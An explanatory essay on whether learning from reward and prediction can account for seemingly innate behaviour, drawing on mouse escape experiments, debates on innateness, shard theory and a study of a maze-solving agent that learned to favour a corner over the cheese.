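# Can reinforcement and supervised learning explain behaviour that looks innate?

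## The question and the learning methods behind it

Some behaviour appears so early in life, and in such similar form across a species, that it looks innate. Genes may specify it, or every member of the species may learn it quickly from experiences they all share. Biologists and psychologists have long disagreed about which behaviours are innate and which are learned. Artificial intelligence offers a new way to study the question, because engineers now build systems that start with almost no knowledge and learn from simple feedback, and researchers can check what these systems learn and what they miss.

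*Rapid Innate Defensive Responses of Mice to Looming Visual Stimuli* (Yilmaz and Meister, 2013) describes one kind of behaviour that looks innate. The experimenters put laboratory mice one at a time into a box with a monitor for a ceiling and a nest in one corner. After ten quiet minutes, a black disc appeared overhead and grew from 2 to 20 degrees of the animal's visual field in a quarter of a second, much as a diving hawk might. Most of the ten mice ran for the nest, three of them before the disc had finished growing, and the others froze. They reacted this way the first time they saw the disc. The trigger was also narrow. A white disc, or a disc that darkened without growing, set off no flight within a second, and a black disc expanding beneath the floor set off none.

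A baby, by contrast, learns to reach for juice from experience. It waves its arms about and sometimes happens to bring a cup to its mouth. The juice tastes sweet, and over the following weeks the waving turns into a competent reach. Shard theory, a proposal about the origin of human values, takes episodes of this kind as its model. This explanation doesn't require the genes to contain a plan for reaching towards juice. Can the same process also explain the mouse's flight, and if not, what is missing?

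### Three kinds of learning

In reinforcement learning, actions or computations that led to reward become more likely in similar situations. The baby with the juice is an example. The reward indicates how good the learner's behaviour was, but not what the learner should have done instead.

Supervised learning gives the learner more information than reinforcement learning does, because another source supplies the correct answer to compare with the learner's output. A child points at a spaniel and says "cat", a parent says "dog", and the child adjusts. Rich Sutton, one of the founders of modern reinforcement learning, used games to illustrate the difference in KDnuggets' *Interview with Rich Sutton, the Father of Reinforcement Learning* (2017). A program that learns by reinforcement needs only the result of the game. A supervised program needs examples of correct moves, say from a human expert.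 Ordinary play does not provide these examples, and learning from them limits the program to the expert's level.

Self-supervised learning is supervised learning in which the correct answer is part of the data itself. For example, a learner can guess the hidden last word of a sentence and then check it against the real one. Udell's *Shard Theory* (2022), an overview of that theory, suggests that human vision learns in a similar way: the brain predicts what is at the edge of the visual field, then checks the prediction when the eyes turn there. This requires no teacher, and the supply of answers never runs out. Udell thinks any highly intelligent reinforcement learner will need something like self-supervised learning, because rewards are too rare to train a randomly initialized network in a complicated world.

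The boundaries between these kinds of learning are less firm than their names suggest. *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021), a textbook, explains that one can turn a supervised problem into a reinforcement problem by giving the agent one action for each possible label and rewarding the right one. The two versions differ in how much information the feedback gives the learner, and that difference matters a good deal for the mouse.

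### Credit assignment and the starting state

Credit assignment is the process that determines which earlier computations a reward should strengthen. For example, a baby who reaches for juice may also have kicked, cried and stared at the ceiling before tasting it. Credit assignment can be very crude and still work. Udell suggests that the human brain may strengthen everything that was running over the last thirty seconds, except what was already running just before that. This rule would strengthen some useless twitches along with the reach, but over many repetitions it would strengthen the reach more, because the twitches precede juice only by accident. Learning this way requires an animal to survive long enough to get those repetitions.

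In an artificial neural network, reward strengthens weights, the numbers that set how strongly one unit influences another. The connections between nerve cells play a similar part in a brain. A learner's starting state is the connections and weights it has before the learning under discussion begins. Designers of artificial networks commonly choose the starting weights at random. Such a network still gives an output for every input from the beginning, but the output is useless.

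The architecture specifies how many units a network has and which of them connect to each other. Together with the rule for changing the weights, it gives the learner an inductive bias, a tendency to find some patterns more readily than others. For example, a network whose units each receive input from a small patch of an image will find edges and corners more easily than patterns scattered across the whole image. An inductive bias can make a behaviour quick to learn but, unlike suitable starting weights, does not by itself supply the behaviour before learning begins.

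Even those who lean most heavily on learning accept that some of a newborn's behaviour is hardcoded, meaning that the genome specifies it before any experience. Udell describes a cortex that starts out random and gives random outputs, but attributes babies' reflexes to the brainstem, where the genome has hardcoded them. An essay in the magazine Asterisk is sympathetic to the idea that the cortex learns nearly everything, but it too attributes the reflexes an animal must have from birth to older parts of the brain. The two sides disagree about how much is hardcoded.

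### Three timescales

Something can shape behaviour on three quite different timescales, and a good deal of confusion comes from running them together.

The slowest learning method is selection across generations. Animals whose inherited wiring suits their surroundings leave more descendants, so the wiring spreads, although no individual has learned anything. *The neural basis of species-specific defensive behaviour in Peromyscus mice* (Baier, Reinhard and colleagues, 2025) compared two sister species of deer mice, one from dense prairie vegetation and one from open fields. Both species saw the same expanding dark shape. When the arena had a shelter, 21 of 28 prairie mice ran, compared with 6 of 26 open-field mice. The open-field mice mostly froze. All the animals were born in the laboratory, so different encounters with hawks cannot explain the difference. Selection resembles reinforcement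 learning because both work by trial and error, but selection's feedback is far coarser. It depends on an animal's whole life and doesn't identify the computation that saved the animal.

Development before birth is faster. Genes guide the growth of nerve cells and their connections with no reward from the outside world, although activity within the growing tissue may already be changing those connections. Birth only roughly marks the end of this phase. Albrecht, Ramirez and colleagues (2025) note in *Developmental analysis of visually evoked defensive behavior identifies age and sex-specific responses* that mice open their eyes in the second week after birth. Their visual circuits mature after that.

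Animals also learn during life, and this learning begins sooner than the phrase "first exposure" suggests. The mice that Yilmaz and Meister tested had never seen the disc, but they were 8 to 12 weeks old and had been seeing other things for weeks. *Development and experience-dependent modulation of the defensive behaviors of mice* (Narushima, Agetsuma and Nabekura, 2022) reports tests on mice of various ages that had never seen such a disc. Mice 21 days old fled on about 18% of trials, and mice 28 days old on about 66%. Other mice, kept in darkness for the week between those ages, fled on only 22% of trials, compared with 54% for mice kept in a similar box with ordinary lighting. The dark-reared mice also froze more often, so they had evidently noticed the disc.

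Nobody had rewarded these mice for running from a disc, yet ordinary visual experience affected whether they ran. This is a problem for the view that the escape response is complete at birth. It also gives little support to an account based on reward, since a week of light may only have brought the visual system into working order.

### How fast reward makes a response reliable

A small calculation helps to separate what reward can explain from what it cannot. Take an agent with a single decision, to respond or not, and a single weight, θ. It responds with probability

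p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)),

an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. At θ = 0 the agent responds half the time. Suppose that every response earns a reward, and that each rewarded response adds 1 − p to θ. If the agent does not respond, it gets no reward and θ stays where it was.

The rule is a simple case of one from Williams (1992), *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*, an early and widely used treatment of learning from reward in neural networks. Under Williams's rule, a weight changes by the product of the learning rate, the reward, the input, and the difference between what the unit did (1 for responding, 0 for not) and its probability of responding, p. When the learning rate, reward and input are all 1, a response changes the weight by 1 − p.

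The first reward therefore adds 0.5 to θ, the second adds about 0.38 and the third about 0.29.

| Rewards so far | θ | Probability of responding |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.62 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.71 |
| 3 | 1.17 | 0.76 |
| 10 | 2.26 | 0.91 |

Three rewards raise the probability of a response from 50% to 75%, and a higher learning rate would require fewer. A behaviour that appears early in life could therefore still be learned. If an animal does something reliably by its second week, it may have learned to do so from a few experiences in its first.

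In the top row of the table, no reward has arrived yet, so p depends entirely on the starting value of θ. An agent whose first response is already reliable must have started with a high θ that did not come from reward for that response. Selection or development might have raised it. Earlier learning about something else might also have done so, if the new situation is similar enough for that learning to carry over. This is the best reply available to someone who wants to explain the mouse's behaviour by learning, but they must then say what the mouse could have learned earlier that would make it run from a dark disc expanding above it and ignore a white one.

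Nor does the behaviour of mice over repeated trials look like the table. Albrecht and colleagues showed the disc to inexperienced mice five times in a day, and in most groups the responses fell away after the first one or two trials. Adult females were the exception on that first day. Learning is plainly going on here, but it is learning to stop: the disc comes and nothing bad follows. (The first response is also less than certain. In the same study the typical two-month-old male reacted on about 40% of first-day trials and the typical female on about 60%, so "reliable" is a matter of degree.)

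If the agent instead starts at θ = −7, it responds about once in 1,100 occasions. Reward still follows every response, but the first one takes 1,100 occasions on average, and afterwards the agent still responds only once in 400. Reaching even odds takes eight rewards and, on average, about 1,750 occasions. The average change in θ per occasion is p(1 − p), where p is the chance of responding and 1 − p is the step that follows a response. This is 0.25 for the coin-tossing agent and about 0.0009 for this one. If p is zero, the response never occurs, so no reward, however large, can strengthen it.

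This is why Williams calls searching behaviour a necessary component of any reinforcement learning algorithm. Murphy's *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a survey of the field, gives the example of a gambler at a row of slot machines, who can find out which one pays best only by pulling the arms. The gambler can survive some bad pulls, but a mouse beneath a hawk does not get 1,750 tries, and perhaps not even two. Asterisk's essay applies the same reasoning to survival and reproduction as rewards, because an animal that waited to learn from them would die, or at best fail to mate, before it learned.

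The agent would learn much faster if a teacher supplied the correct answer, "respond", on every occasion, whatever the agent did. The standard supervised rule for this agent would add 1 − p to θ each time, without waiting for the agent to respond by chance. An agent starting at θ = −7 would be more likely than not to respond after eight occasions. But the teacher would already have to recognise the expanding disc, and we would still need to explain where the teacher came from.

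### Why alignment researchers took it up

Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues define the alignment problem in *AI alignment is a human problem* as the challenge of ensuring that AI systems behave in ways that humans prefer. Quintin Pope and Alex Turner hold that human values form when rewards strengthen the thoughts that led to those rewards, a proposal summarised in CHAI's *The Shard Theory of Human Values*. A 2023 interview with Pope on the podcast AXRP introduces shard theory as a perspective that looks for similarities between AI training and human learning within a lifetime. If human values come from simple rewards plus learning, human development is evidence about how to train an AI, and there are billions of cases to study. If genes directly supply much of the content of those values, a machine given the same rewards and upbringing could turn out quite unlike a person.

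## What it means for a behaviour to be innate

Someone who calls the mouse's flight innate may mean that mice can do it at birth, that they never learned it, or that all mice do it. In 1991 the biologist Patrick Bateson counted six meanings of the word, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Distinction Between Innate and Acquired Characteristics* (2009): present at birth, not learned, shared by the whole species, due to a genetic difference, unchanging throughout development, and adapted by evolution. Bateson complained that researchers find evidence for one of these and then assume another. For example, they may assume that a trait present at birth is hard to change. Bateson's own work on imprinting, the process by which a young bird becomes attached to an object, showed that early traits are often very sensitive to particular experiences.

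Scientific training seems to do little to stop people from calling a behaviour innate because of a single property, such as being typical of the species. When Knobe and Samuels gave people descriptions of birdsong in 2013, scientists were as ready as anyone else to call a song innate on this basis, though the sample of scientists was fairly small.

### Six properties that come apart

A behaviour is universal if all normal members of the species show it, and robust if it develops in much the same way under different upbringings. Selection has shaped it if it exists because ancestors who had it left more descendants. "Unlearned" is harder to define, because psychologists disagree about what learning is. A broad definition counts as learning any process that extracts information from input according to a set of rules.

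Heritability is easy to misread because it describes a population, not an individual. Broad heritability is a ratio:

H² = (variance due to genetic differences) / (total variance),

where the variance measures how much individuals differ in the trait. Nearly all humans have two legs, and most of those who don't have lost one in an accident. Hardly any of the variance is genetic, so the heritability of having two legs is close to zero. Heritability can also be high for something that every individual learns. Suppose that all the young birds in a flock copy the same adult song, and that genetic differences in hearing explain most of the differences in how well they copy it. Their accuracy is then highly heritable, though each bird learned its song. For the same reason, evidence that human values are heritable, which some critics of shard theory put forward, does not by itself show that values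 are unlearned.

In *Innateness and the sciences*, Mameli and Bateson (2006) looked for counterexamples to each proposed definition. The table uses several of their cases, along with the copied song.

| Case | At birth | Unlearned | Universal | Heritable | Robust | Selected for |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Having two legs | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Limbs malformed by the drug thalidomide in the womb | Yes | Yes | No | No | No | No |
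| A newborn's memory of a sound heard in the womb | Yes | No | No | No | No | No |
| The belief that water is a liquid | No | No | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| A song that young birds copy from adults | No | No | Yes | Can be | No | Partly |

Any two columns differ in at least one row, so no two of these properties are the same. For example, every child acquires the belief about water, and only a very strange upbringing would prevent it, yet children learn it from experience with water. A behaviour can therefore be universal and robust simply because everyone learns it from similar experience.

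Robustness covers both reliable development and resistance to later change, and a behaviour can have one without the other. Babies reliably begin to smile in their fifth or sixth week, but social life then alters the smile a good deal. Upbringing easily shapes many food preferences, but later experience hardly changes them.

### Lorenz, Lehrman and the pecking chick

The best-known dispute over these properties concerned the pecking of newly hatched chicks. Konrad Lorenz was a founder of ethology, the study of behaviour as a product of evolution. In his early work, he considered a behaviour innate if it had a constant form, was typical of the species, developed in animals raised alone, and appeared fully formed without practice. Pecking seemed to meet these criteria, and Lorenz regarded it as an adaptation, something chicks do because natural selection favoured ancestors that did it.

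The psychologist Zing-Yang Kuo had already looked for the origins of pecking before the chick hatches. *Zing-Yang Kuo and behavior epigenesis based on animal experiments* (Qian, Chen and Guo, 2018) recounts how he devised a way to open an egg and watch the embryo without harming it. Kuo saw the embryo's head bob and traced this movement to its heartbeat. On this account, pecking is an after-effect of the bobbing. Kuo was generally suspicious of appeals to instinct, and elsewhere showed that kittens could grow up to kill rats, fear them or play with them, depending on how they were raised.

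Daniel Lehrman, an American psychologist, used Kuo's account in a 1953 attack on Lorenz. Lehrman accepted that untaught animals perform typical, stereotyped behaviour, but he argued that this behaviour develops in steps rather than being already present in the fertilised egg. Each step depends on the animal's existing structure, its activity and its surroundings. Lehrman wrote that calling a behaviour innate "adds nothing to an understanding of the developmental process involved". He thought the word obscured these steps and encouraged researchers to stop looking for them.

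This old argument has had some influence on shard theory. In *Human values & biases are inaccessible to the genome* (2022), Alex Turner argues that genes cannot directly detect the concepts a brain learns. After a conversation with the researcher Richard Ngo, Turner raised his estimate of the chance that the genome has access to several interesting mental events from 4% to about 8%. He later lowered it to 3%, partly because of Lehrman's use of Kuo. The evidence from pecking hardly supports such a specific conclusion. It concerns how a simple movement develops, and a chick can peck without any learned concept for its genes to detect. Seeing an embryo bob its head before it pecks also doesn't prove that the bobbing is necessary. To test that, an experimenter would have to prevent the bobbing and see whether the hatchling still pecked.

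Lorenz had a different objection. If pecking is merely left over from a heartbeat, it is a coincidence that the movement also gets the chick its food. Browne, in *Konrad Lorenz on Instinct and Phylogenetic Information*, explains how Lorenz rebuilt his theory around this point in 1965. He conceded that no behaviour as a whole is innate, because every behaviour needs an environment in which to develop. What can be innate is the information that makes a behaviour fit its environment, and this can only come from the animal's own learning or from natural selection. Lorenz (1965), *Evolution and Modification of Behavior*, describes the species itself as gaining information about its surroundings and storing it in its genes.

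Calluses illustrate what it means for a trait to be innate. A worker's palms harden where tools rub them, so the pattern of calluses reflects that person's own history. Ostriches hatch with calluses already in place where their legs will press on the ground. The chick's own experience can't explain why the calluses are in the right places, so Lorenz looked to its ancestors for the explanation.

Browne adds a case from the biologist Ernst Mayr. In most populations of sticklebacks, a small fish, males have red bellies and females court them. In one stream system on the Olympic Peninsula, in the north-western United States, the males turned black about 8,000 years ago. When offered a choice, females from that population still picked the red male five times out of six. They could not have learned from local males that red marks a good mate.

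Lehrman replied in 1970 that no clear line separates experience that gives an animal information from experience that merely keeps its development going. A mallard duckling, for example, recognises the call of adult mallards better if it has heard its own calls while still in the egg, although the two calls differ in many ways. Hearing its own calls does more than keep the duckling alive, but it does not give it the adult call. In such cases Lorenz's two sources are hard to tell apart. Even so, Lorenz and Lehrman were largely answering different questions. A full account of pecking has to explain both how each chick comes to peck and why the resulting behaviour is useful.

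### The deprivation experiment

Lorenz's main tool was the deprivation experiment, in which an experimenter raises an animal without the experience from which it could have learned a behaviour, then presents the situation that normally prompts that behaviour. For example, an experimenter can raise a songbird from the egg without letting it hear its own species, then listen to what it sings the following spring. Many songbird species need to hear adults to sing properly. The brown-headed cowbird, which lays its eggs in other birds' nests, sings a fair approximation of its species' song without having heard it.

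The experiment is meant to remove only relevant experience. An animal must still eat, breathe and move, and it could not learn its species' song from its food. But the experimenter has to judge beforehand what is relevant, and the duckling example shows how easy it is to misjudge this. Someone who kept duck eggs away from adult ducks would naturally but wrongly think they had removed every useful sound.

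Niko Tinbergen, the other leading founder of ethology, came to agree with Lehrman that a success in this experiment shows only that the animal did not need the experience that the experimenter withheld. It may have needed something else. The animal may also have learned the behaviour before the deprivation began. *How not to identify innate behaviors* imagines a chick that acquires a habit of pecking through conditioning inside the egg. An experimenter who begins the deprivation at hatching would see the chick peck at once and wrongly conclude that the behaviour was innate.

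When a deprived animal fails to show a behaviour, the result is also ambiguous, because deprivation can damage the animal. The young mice that spent a week in darkness fled less from the expanding disc, but perhaps only because their visual system had not matured. *Origins of Knowledge*, a review of early knowledge in animals, therefore recommends birds such as chickens and ducks, which walk and feed so soon after hatching that researchers need to withhold experience only briefly. In *Visually Inexperienced Chicks Exhibit Spontaneous Preference for Biological Motion Patterns*, researchers hatched chicks in darkness and then showed them moving points of light. The first time they saw the points, the chicks preferred to approach those that moved like an animal, even when the animal was a cat. Visual learning cannot explain this preference, but development inside the egg may.

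### A songbird that learns an innate song

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies how a brain-like AI might work, illustrates the difficulty with an imaginary bird. Its brainstem can assess how good a song sounds but contains no instructions for producing one, so the rest of its brain has to find the song by trial and error.

At first the bird produces noise. Now and then a sound comes slightly closer to the song that the brainstem selects for, and the brainstem sends out a reward. Credit assignment strengthens whatever motor activity produced that sound, so the bird makes similar sounds more often, and some of these come closer still. The brainstem has to reward partial successes, because if it rewarded only the finished song, the bird would be in the same position as the agent that almost never responds, and would probably die before its first reward.

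After enough practice, the bird sings the song of its species, even if it has never heard another bird. The song is innate by Lorenz's test, and selection supplied the information about how it should sound. Yet the bird learned to sing it through ordinary reinforcement learning, and its first attempts were useless. A bird deafened at hatching would never learn the song, because its brainstem would have no sound to evaluate.

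Even if no real species works exactly like this, the example shows that a behaviour that develops without a teacher, and in the same form in every member of a species, may still be learned through reward. The genes must then specify how to judge a song, which may be much simpler than specifying how to sing it.

### What learning from scratch does not mean

Byrnes uses the term "learning from scratch" for a system whose outputs are useless at first and become useful only through learning within a lifetime. Byrnes thinks more than 90% of the human brain, including the cortex, learns this way, while the hypothalamus and brainstem do not.

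A system that learns from scratch produces no useful output at the start, but it may contain a great deal of genetic information in its learning rules, its large-scale wiring and the settings that control how fast each part learns. Saying that the brain learns from scratch therefore doesn't imply that it begins as a blank slate. Byrnes would still use the term "learning from scratch" if 50,000 parts of the cortex ran 50,000 different learning algorithms.

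A behaviour can also be learned from scratch and still be due to nature more than nurture. The songbird learns its song from scratch, but a better environment would not give it a different song. Byrnes also claims only that particular parts of the brain learn from scratch. Other parts can produce complete behaviours without it. Byrnes's example is a circuit in the mouse brainstem that detects an approaching bird and connects directly to another circuit that makes the mouse run.

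Plasticity means that something in the brain changes lastingly under certain conditions. Learning requires plasticity, but so does keeping a simple count. A video game, for example, updates a player's health and possessions without learning anything. Byrnes expects the hypothalamus and brainstem to contain many changeable quantities of this sort, but acknowledges that in principle there is no sharp line between this kind of change and learning.

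One reader of Byrnes's proposal asked whether the brain's "start" is when the first synapses form, when surplus ones disappear, or at birth. The choice matters because spontaneous activity in the retina shapes the visual system before the eyes open. Byrnes proposed a different test, which is whether a program that does what the cortex does, for the same reasons, would look like a learning algorithm that starts with useless outputs. This avoids choosing a date, but nobody can yet run the test. In animal experiments, it is more practical to name the starting point and say what the animal had already experienced by then.

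### Philosophers' definitions

Philosophers have tried to find a single definition that survives such cases. Richard Samuels proposed that a mental trait is innate if it is psychologically primitive, meaning that psychology can use it to explain other things but cannot explain how it arose, though biology may. This fits the intuition that learned traits are not innate, since learning is a psychological process. But brain damage can make someone believe that an impostor has replaced their spouse, and the definition would count this belief as innate because no psychological process explains how it arose. Samuels therefore added that the trait must arise in normal development. Critics reply that it is unclear what counts as normal, or where psychology stops and biology begins.

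André Ariew instead defines innateness in terms of canalization, a term from the biologist C. H. Waddington. A trait is canalized to the degree that development reaches the same end despite changes in its starting conditions and surroundings. For Ariew, innateness is therefore a matter of degree, which fits the evidence from animals better than a strict division does. But Mallon and Weinberg object in *Innateness as Closed Process Invariance* that both canalization and primitiveness count too many traits as innate. The invented bird's song is highly canalized against the loss of its parents but not at all against the loss of its hearing, so anyone who uses canalization to define innateness has to say which changes count.

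In *Innateness in Mind*, a recent defence of nativism, Carruthers adopts the simplest definition of innate, which is "unlearned". Universality, early appearance and a plausible evolutionary function are then evidence that a trait is innate, strongest in combination, rather than part of what the word means. Carruthers adds that nativists and their opponents both accept some innate learning mechanisms, since nobody can learn how to learn from nothing. They disagree about whether those mechanisms are few and general or many and specialised. The desert ant has a specialised mechanism for finding its way home. It keeps a running tally of its turns and steps as it wanders in search of food, then walks almost straight back to its nest. On each trip it learns where the nest is, using a calculation it never had to learn.

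On this definition, the bird's song is learned and its judge is innate. This seems the most useful way to divide the case because it singles out the part that reward cannot supply. However, the definition doesn't cover how the judge develops, so Lehrman's question remains open for both the judge and the song.

### Four tests

No single property determines whether a behaviour is innate, so it helps to ask what would happen to the behaviour under different conditions. The simplest test is to look at what an agent does the first time it meets a situation, before it has had any feedback on it. The invented bird's first attempt at singing is noise. A competent first response, like the mouse's, could still come from earlier learning about something else.

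Deprivation experiments can reveal some of that earlier learning. A bird kept from other birds still develops its song, but a bird that cannot hear does not. It takes both experiments to show that the song's development depends on hearing but not on the presence of other birds.

An experimenter can also place an animal in surroundings that would teach a learner the opposite of the usual behaviour, as researchers have done with newly hatched chicks. Suppose a young bird hears only the song of another species. It will learn that song if it copies its neighbours, but it will still learn its own species' song if it is guided only by its brainstem.

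The last test is to change the reward and keep the rest of the experience the same. In an artificial agent this may take one line of code, while in the bird it would mean altering the judge. If the song changes to suit the new judge, reward was shaping it. But a behaviour can respond to reward without having originated from it. Carruthers gives the example of bitter tastes, which people dislike without learning to, though many later come to enjoy them.

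## Shard theory: values built by reward and prediction

The imaginary songbird needs a built-in judge and can learn the rest, and shard theory explains human values in much the same way. Quintin Pope and Alex Turner proposed it in a 2022 post on the AI Alignment Forum. They treat a value as an influence on decisions that depends on context. Someone who values juice is more likely to adopt plans that lead to juice, at least in situations that bring juice to mind. A shard is a set of such influences that grew out of similar past rewards, and a person's values are a collection of shards.

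### Three assumptions about the brain

Pope and Turner assume that the cortex starts out locally random. Under this assumption, genes may determine the cortex's large-scale layout, including which regions connect to which, but they do not specify most of the fine wiring within a region. Evidence that genes influence the large-scale connections therefore does not contradict the assumption.

Shard theory also assumes that the brain does self-supervised learning. The brain constantly predicts what it will see, hear and think next, and corrects itself when it is wrong. This learning requires no reward, and it builds a world model, which represents how things are and what would happen if the person acted differently.

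Finally, shard theory assumes that the brain does reinforcement learning from a hardcoded reward system. Genes specify circuits outside the cortex that respond to simple things, such as sugar on the tongue. When one of these circuits fires, credit assignment strengthens the thoughts that led up to it. According to Udell's *Shard Theory*, these circuits detect at most simple patterns in the senses, so they reinforce computations "blindly".

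A cortex that starts out random may still learn some things quickly later. Pope told AXRP about an experiment in which researchers trained a network to judge whether points lay inside a circle. After training, correcting its answer for a single point near the edge tended to change the radius of the whole circle rather than just dent it there. Pope concludes that a network's inductive biases come largely from its data, and expects the same of brains. If so, a mouse that has been seeing for weeks might learn about a new danger from one example, though it would still need that example.

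### From a taste of juice to a value

Suppose genes specify a circuit that produces a reward when a hungry baby tastes sugar. The baby happens to grab a pouch of apple juice and sip from it. The reward strengthens whatever computations produced the grab, and after some repetitions the baby has a rule like "if there is a juice pouch in the middle of my view, move my arm towards it". This is little more than a trained reflex. The baby can do nothing about juice behind it, because nothing in view triggers the rule.

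Meanwhile, the baby has been building a world model through prediction, and the model begins to represent objects that are out of sight. One day the model represents juice behind the baby, and the baby happens to turn round. It sees the pouch, grabs it as the old rule dictates, and drinks. The reward strengthens the turn as well as the grab, so the baby becomes more likely to turn round when it believes there is juice behind it. Udell describes a similar chain in which a baby's random crying brings a lollipop close enough to grab, so that reward strengthens both the crying and the grabbing.

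Planning also develops from prediction and reward. By now, self-supervised learning has trained the baby to predict the effects of many of its own movements. A rule such as "if this movement would bring juice into view, make it" only has to connect those predictions to an existing tendency to grab juice. Reward strengthens the rule whenever it works, and a chain of such rules amounts to a crude plan.

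Meanwhile, other rewards build other shards, such as one that steers the baby towards friendly adults. A baby that kept turning back and forth between the juice and the adult would reach neither, so reward favours settling on one plan. Pope and Turner describe this competition between shards as bidding. An active juice shard makes the baby more likely to carry out plans that the world model predicts will end in juice. "Bidding" is a metaphor, and a simple shard need not have wishes as a person does.

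In adults, the competition can extend over time. Daniel Filan, the host of AXRP, gave Pope the example of someone who keeps Oreos out of reach to avoid temptation. Pope replied that a person who assigned one fixed value to biscuits and another to fitness would have no reason to do this. It makes sense if the sight of a biscuit activates a strong shard that is otherwise mostly inactive, because the other shards can win by keeping the biscuits out of sight.

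### Why the child values juice and not reward

Pope described reward to AXRP as "the chisel" that shapes values. Reward can only strengthen computations that took place. When the baby reached for the pouch, its brain was representing a pouch and an arm movement, but not its own reward circuit, which the baby knows nothing about. Credit assignment therefore strengthens computations about juice and can't strengthen one of the form "do whatever triggers the reward circuit", because no such computation took place.

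Pope and Turner apply this to an adult who likes juice and could have an electrode implanted to stimulate the sugar circuit directly. Someone who valued the reward signal would accept. Pope and Turner expect the juice shard to influence the person against the operation, because the person's world model predicts that they would drink less juice after it. Udell gives heroin as a real example. Most people know it would strongly activate their reward circuits but avoid it because they foresee what it would do to everything else they care about.

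The heroin case is weaker evidence than it looks, because someone who wanted only to maximise their lifetime pleasure might also avoid heroin. The mechanism also allows people to value pleasure. An older child may think "this will taste lovely" just before drinking, and the reward will then strengthen that thought along with the others. But shard theory implies that a desire for pleasure has to develop like any other value, and that it will usually compete with other values.

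### What the theory claims about early behaviour

In shard theory, the cortex starts out random, but babies still have reflexes at birth, which Udell attributes to the brainstem. Learning has to explain what comes later, namely people's values and biases.

Shard theory also allows for evolution's influence on values. Its proponents agreed with a reader who took them to mean a general learning algorithm plus a set of evolutionary nudges towards such things as friendship, eating when hungry and avoiding what is disgusting. They deny that genes determine a large part of human values in a complicated way, partly because Turner thinks the genome cannot locate the concepts that a brain learns.

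A mouse that flees the first time it sees an expanding disc therefore does not refute shard theory. The theory's supporters can attribute the flight to the brainstem, as they do a baby's reflexes, but then shard theory does not explain it. At most, learning fills in some details. The mice in Yilmaz and Meister's experiment had ten minutes in the box before the disc appeared, and presumably learned where the nest was in that time.

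This concession leaves the theory open to refutation, because its supporters can call a behaviour a reflex only if a simple hardcoded circuit could trigger it. Such a circuit could detect a dark shape growing on the retina, but not a cousin's broken promise. If people everywhere reacted to broken promises in the same way, whatever rewards they had received, that would be evidence against shard theory.

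### Altruism and sunflowers

Pope and Turner apply their theory to a well-known puzzle from the philosopher Peter Singer. Most people would ruin an expensive pair of shoes to save a child drowning in front of them, but few give the same amount of money to save a child far away.

Shard theory's explanation begins with people's past rewards for helping. The genes might specify a crude detector for smiles, for example. When an adult helps a lost child find its parents, the child smiles, and the resulting reward strengthens the thoughts that led to helping. CHAI gives a similar example, in which a friend's smile strengthens the decision to spend time with the friend or tell a joke. People receive nearly all such rewards face to face. The resulting shard therefore activates most strongly when a person in need is visible, less strongly when someone only knows that a particular child exists, and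 least strongly when someone thinks about people suffering somewhere.

This is a reasonable explanation, but Pope and Turner already knew the fact they were explaining. An evolutionary explanation also fits, because our ancestors lived in small groups and rarely had a chance to help strangers far away. A better test would be to study people who have mostly been rewarded for helping others at a distance, perhaps volunteers on a telephone helpline. If shard theory is right, they should favour nearby people less than other people do, provided they did not already differ before they volunteered.

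Pope and Turner use a made-up example to show that the theory can't explain just anything. In it, people reliably become more timid when surrounded by tall sunflowers, which makes it easier to sell them things. Under shard theory, this would require past rewards that strengthened timid thoughts near sunflowers. Most people have had no such rewards and, if anything, have enjoyed looking at the flowers. The theory therefore correctly predicts that the effect does not exist.

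The sunflower effect is an easy test for shard theory, since nobody believed the effect existed. A harder test is a real behaviour with no plausible history of reward, such as the mouse's flight. Shard theory can accommodate that behaviour only because it makes an exception for reflexes.

### A trained agent with a favourite corner

Researchers can study artificial agents more closely, because they know every reward the agents have received. Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), supervised by Turner, studied one such agent in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*. Another team had already trained it on 100,000 mazes to move a mouse towards a piece of cheese. The agent received a reward whenever the mouse reached the cheese, which during training was always in the top-right five-by-five block of squares.

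Mini and colleagues then ran the agent in mazes where the cheese could be anywhere. They examined 5,239 runs in which the routes to the cheese and to the top-right corner separated. The agent reached the cheese in about 71% of them. In many of the others, it went past the turning for the cheese and headed for the corner.

The network's starting weights were useless for solving mazes, and it learned to head for the top right because doing so had always led to cheese. But an observer who had not seen the training might well call this pull towards the corner innate, since it appears the first time the agent meets a maze with the cheese elsewhere, before any feedback on such mazes. A competent first response can therefore come entirely from earlier reward. However, Mini and colleagues did not test whether training with the cheese in a different corner would create a pull towards that corner.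 All fifteen networks they looked at had trained with the cheese in a block at the top right, and only the size of the block varied.

The agent's choices also depended on the situation. Using three distances, such as how far the cheese was from the turning, Mini and colleagues predicted with 82.4% accuracy whether the agent would reach the cheese, compared with 71.4% for always guessing that it would. Cheese that was close in a straight line attracted the agent more, even after they allowed for the number of steps needed to reach it. One would expect this if seeing the cheese nearby activates a cheese shard.

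About halfway through the network, the researchers found eleven channels, each a grid of numbers, that tracked the position of the cheese. Setting one of the 32,768 numbers in that layer to a high value often sent the mouse to the matching place in the maze, past the real cheese. They could also weaken the pull of the cheese and strengthen the pull of the corner by adding or subtracting patterns of activity, and the two changes did not interfere with each other when combined. So the network has at least partly separate mechanisms for seeking the cheese and seeking the corner.

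The separation is not tidy. The researchers had expected a "cheese shard" and a "top-right corner shard", and they dismissed mazes that did not fit as exceptions. They call this a mistake in an earlier write-up, *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network*, because the agent sometimes headed for neither place and its goals were more complex than those two.

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) offers a general explanation for why training left the pull towards the corner in place: situations that distinguish the intended goal from a substitute may be rare in training. Suppose that reaching the cheese earns 10 points and that the cheese is away from the corner in one training maze out of 1,000. An agent that always goes to the corner then loses at most 0.01 points per maze on average, so reward hardly favours cheese-seeking over corner-seeking. The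 paper proposes training the agent more on the situations where it falls furthest short of what it could have earned.

### Changing the rewards

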